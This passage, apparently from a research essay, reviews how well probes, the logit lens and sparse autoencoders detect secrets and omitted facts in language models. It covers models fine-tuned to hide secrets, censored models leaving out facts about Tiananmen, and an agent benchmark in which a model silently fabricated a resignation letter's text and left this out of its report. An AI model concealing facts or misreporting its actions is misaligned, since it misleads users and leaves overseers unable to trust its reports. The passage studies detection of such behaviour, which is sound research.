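On ordinary requests, where the models were using their secrets, the logit lens and the SAE improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools barely helped on the original models, so the signal came from the secret. Lists of words generally helped more than descriptions of latents.

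When a user asked for the secret directly, the internal tools still helped reveal the gender and the coded instruction, but less than starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and letting the model continue. That method, which doesn't look inside the model, succeeded more than 90% of the time on those two secrets. Almost no method worked well for the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues say the internal tools had weaker results because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. The secret was therefore present in the activations in only some runs.

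The three causes of silence can be hard to tell apart. Suppose training has taught the adviser to answer every question about side effects with "please ask your pharmacist". It may never retrieve the fact about lenses, so a probe and an SAE would show nothing, as they would if the model had simply failed to retrieve it. But training caused this silence, and the model could still use the fact in other contexts. Claude 3.5 Haiku can likewise give its default "can't answer" response without representing the missing answer.

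The training data can also make detection look easier than it is. In an earlier version of the study, the data for the two Gemma-based models contained no unrelated chats, and the models' activations were biased towards their secrets. The internal tools then worked unrealistically well on the secret word. The auditor was also always told what kind of secret to look for, and for gender there were only two options.

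### Leaving a fact out and stating a false one

Direct evidence on omission is thin, because most tests either use false statements or count omissions and false statements together.

Casademunt and colleagues come closest to separating them. They studied Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. For 90 questions, they compiled more than 1,500 facts and had another model check whether each response mentioned, left out or contradicted each one.

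The results show that a model can leave out facts it knows. Over ten responses per question, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters correctly mentioned 26% of the facts about sensitive subjects. After fine-tuning on general honesty data unrelated to those subjects, it mentioned 73%, and the additional facts can't have come from that data. This doesn't show whether the original model retrieved the facts and withheld them or never retrieved them. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat also made the answers more truthful, so the honesty training may have weakened the model's tendency to avoid these subjects rather than taught it honesty.

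They also tested deception probes on these models. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own response, but on a larger Qwen3 model it did worse. However, a response counted as untruthful if it had a low honesty score and mentioned at most half the facts, regardless of how many it contradicted. Correctly flagging a response therefore doesn't show that the probe detected the omissions, and the probe never identifies which fact is missing.

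Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on examples of omission, fabrication and exaggeration. The omission probe was best at detecting false denials of hazardous knowledge, but no training set was consistently best across four kinds of lie, and a mixture of all three was never best. The test lies were all false statements, so the experiment does not show whether the omission probe can detect an omission.

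Models sometimes conceal things when they carry out ordinary tasks. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine models work through tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a message from a supposed authority. In one task, the user wanted to send a resignation letter, but the file was empty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote replacement text, attached it and didn't mention this in its report.

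A run counts as concealment only if the model saw the missing fact before writing its report and the report required that fact. The record of the run therefore shows which fact was missing and whether the model received it, but activations alone can't show either. Of the 414 deceptive runs with an agreed type, 343 contained false claims and 69 were concealment.

The study also tested probes, but that test provides almost no evidence about detecting omissions, because 37 of its 39 deceptive runs were false claims, leaving at most two cases of concealment. A probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 19% of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from Gemini, so they couldn't have shown what Gemini represented when it wrote its report.

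A better test could use the same tasks with an open model. Researchers would train a probe for the omitted fact and apply it to the model's activations as it writes the report, comparing runs in which the model conceals the fact with runs in which it discloses it. They would also need runs in which the model never saw the fact, as a baseline.

### When nobody knows what is missing

All of these tests start with a known fact or a known kind of secret. If nobody reviewing the adviser's answer has thought of contact lenses, a probe can't help, because nobody would know to train one for staining.

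SAEs look more promising here. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than ones trained on the original activations. But the concept in each task was specified in advance.

For rifampicin, an SAE might list latents for tuberculosis, liver damage, contraceptive pills, the colour orange and contact lenses. If the model's answer mentions none of them, someone who knows both the drug and the patient has to decide which ones it should have mentioned, because the SAE doesn't show this.

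The list could also be long and mostly uninformative. Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor up to 200 descriptions of latents at a time, and split the work into stages because a small model might not handle so many. When Casademunt and colleagues used an SAE to look for censored facts, a few latents seemed to add information, but most were closely tied to words already in the text and so couldn't reveal what it left out.

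In the successful uses that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers narrow the list of latents to those that predict an outcome, such as which headlines get the most clicks. For omissions, pharmacists could mark thousands of the adviser's answers as complete or incomplete, and researchers could then look for latents that are more active on the incomplete ones. They might find a latent for contact lenses even if no pharmacist had named lenses as a category beforehand. But at least some of the pharmacists would have to notice that the answers missing the fact about lenses were incomplete, and the model would have to omit it often enough for a pattern to appear.
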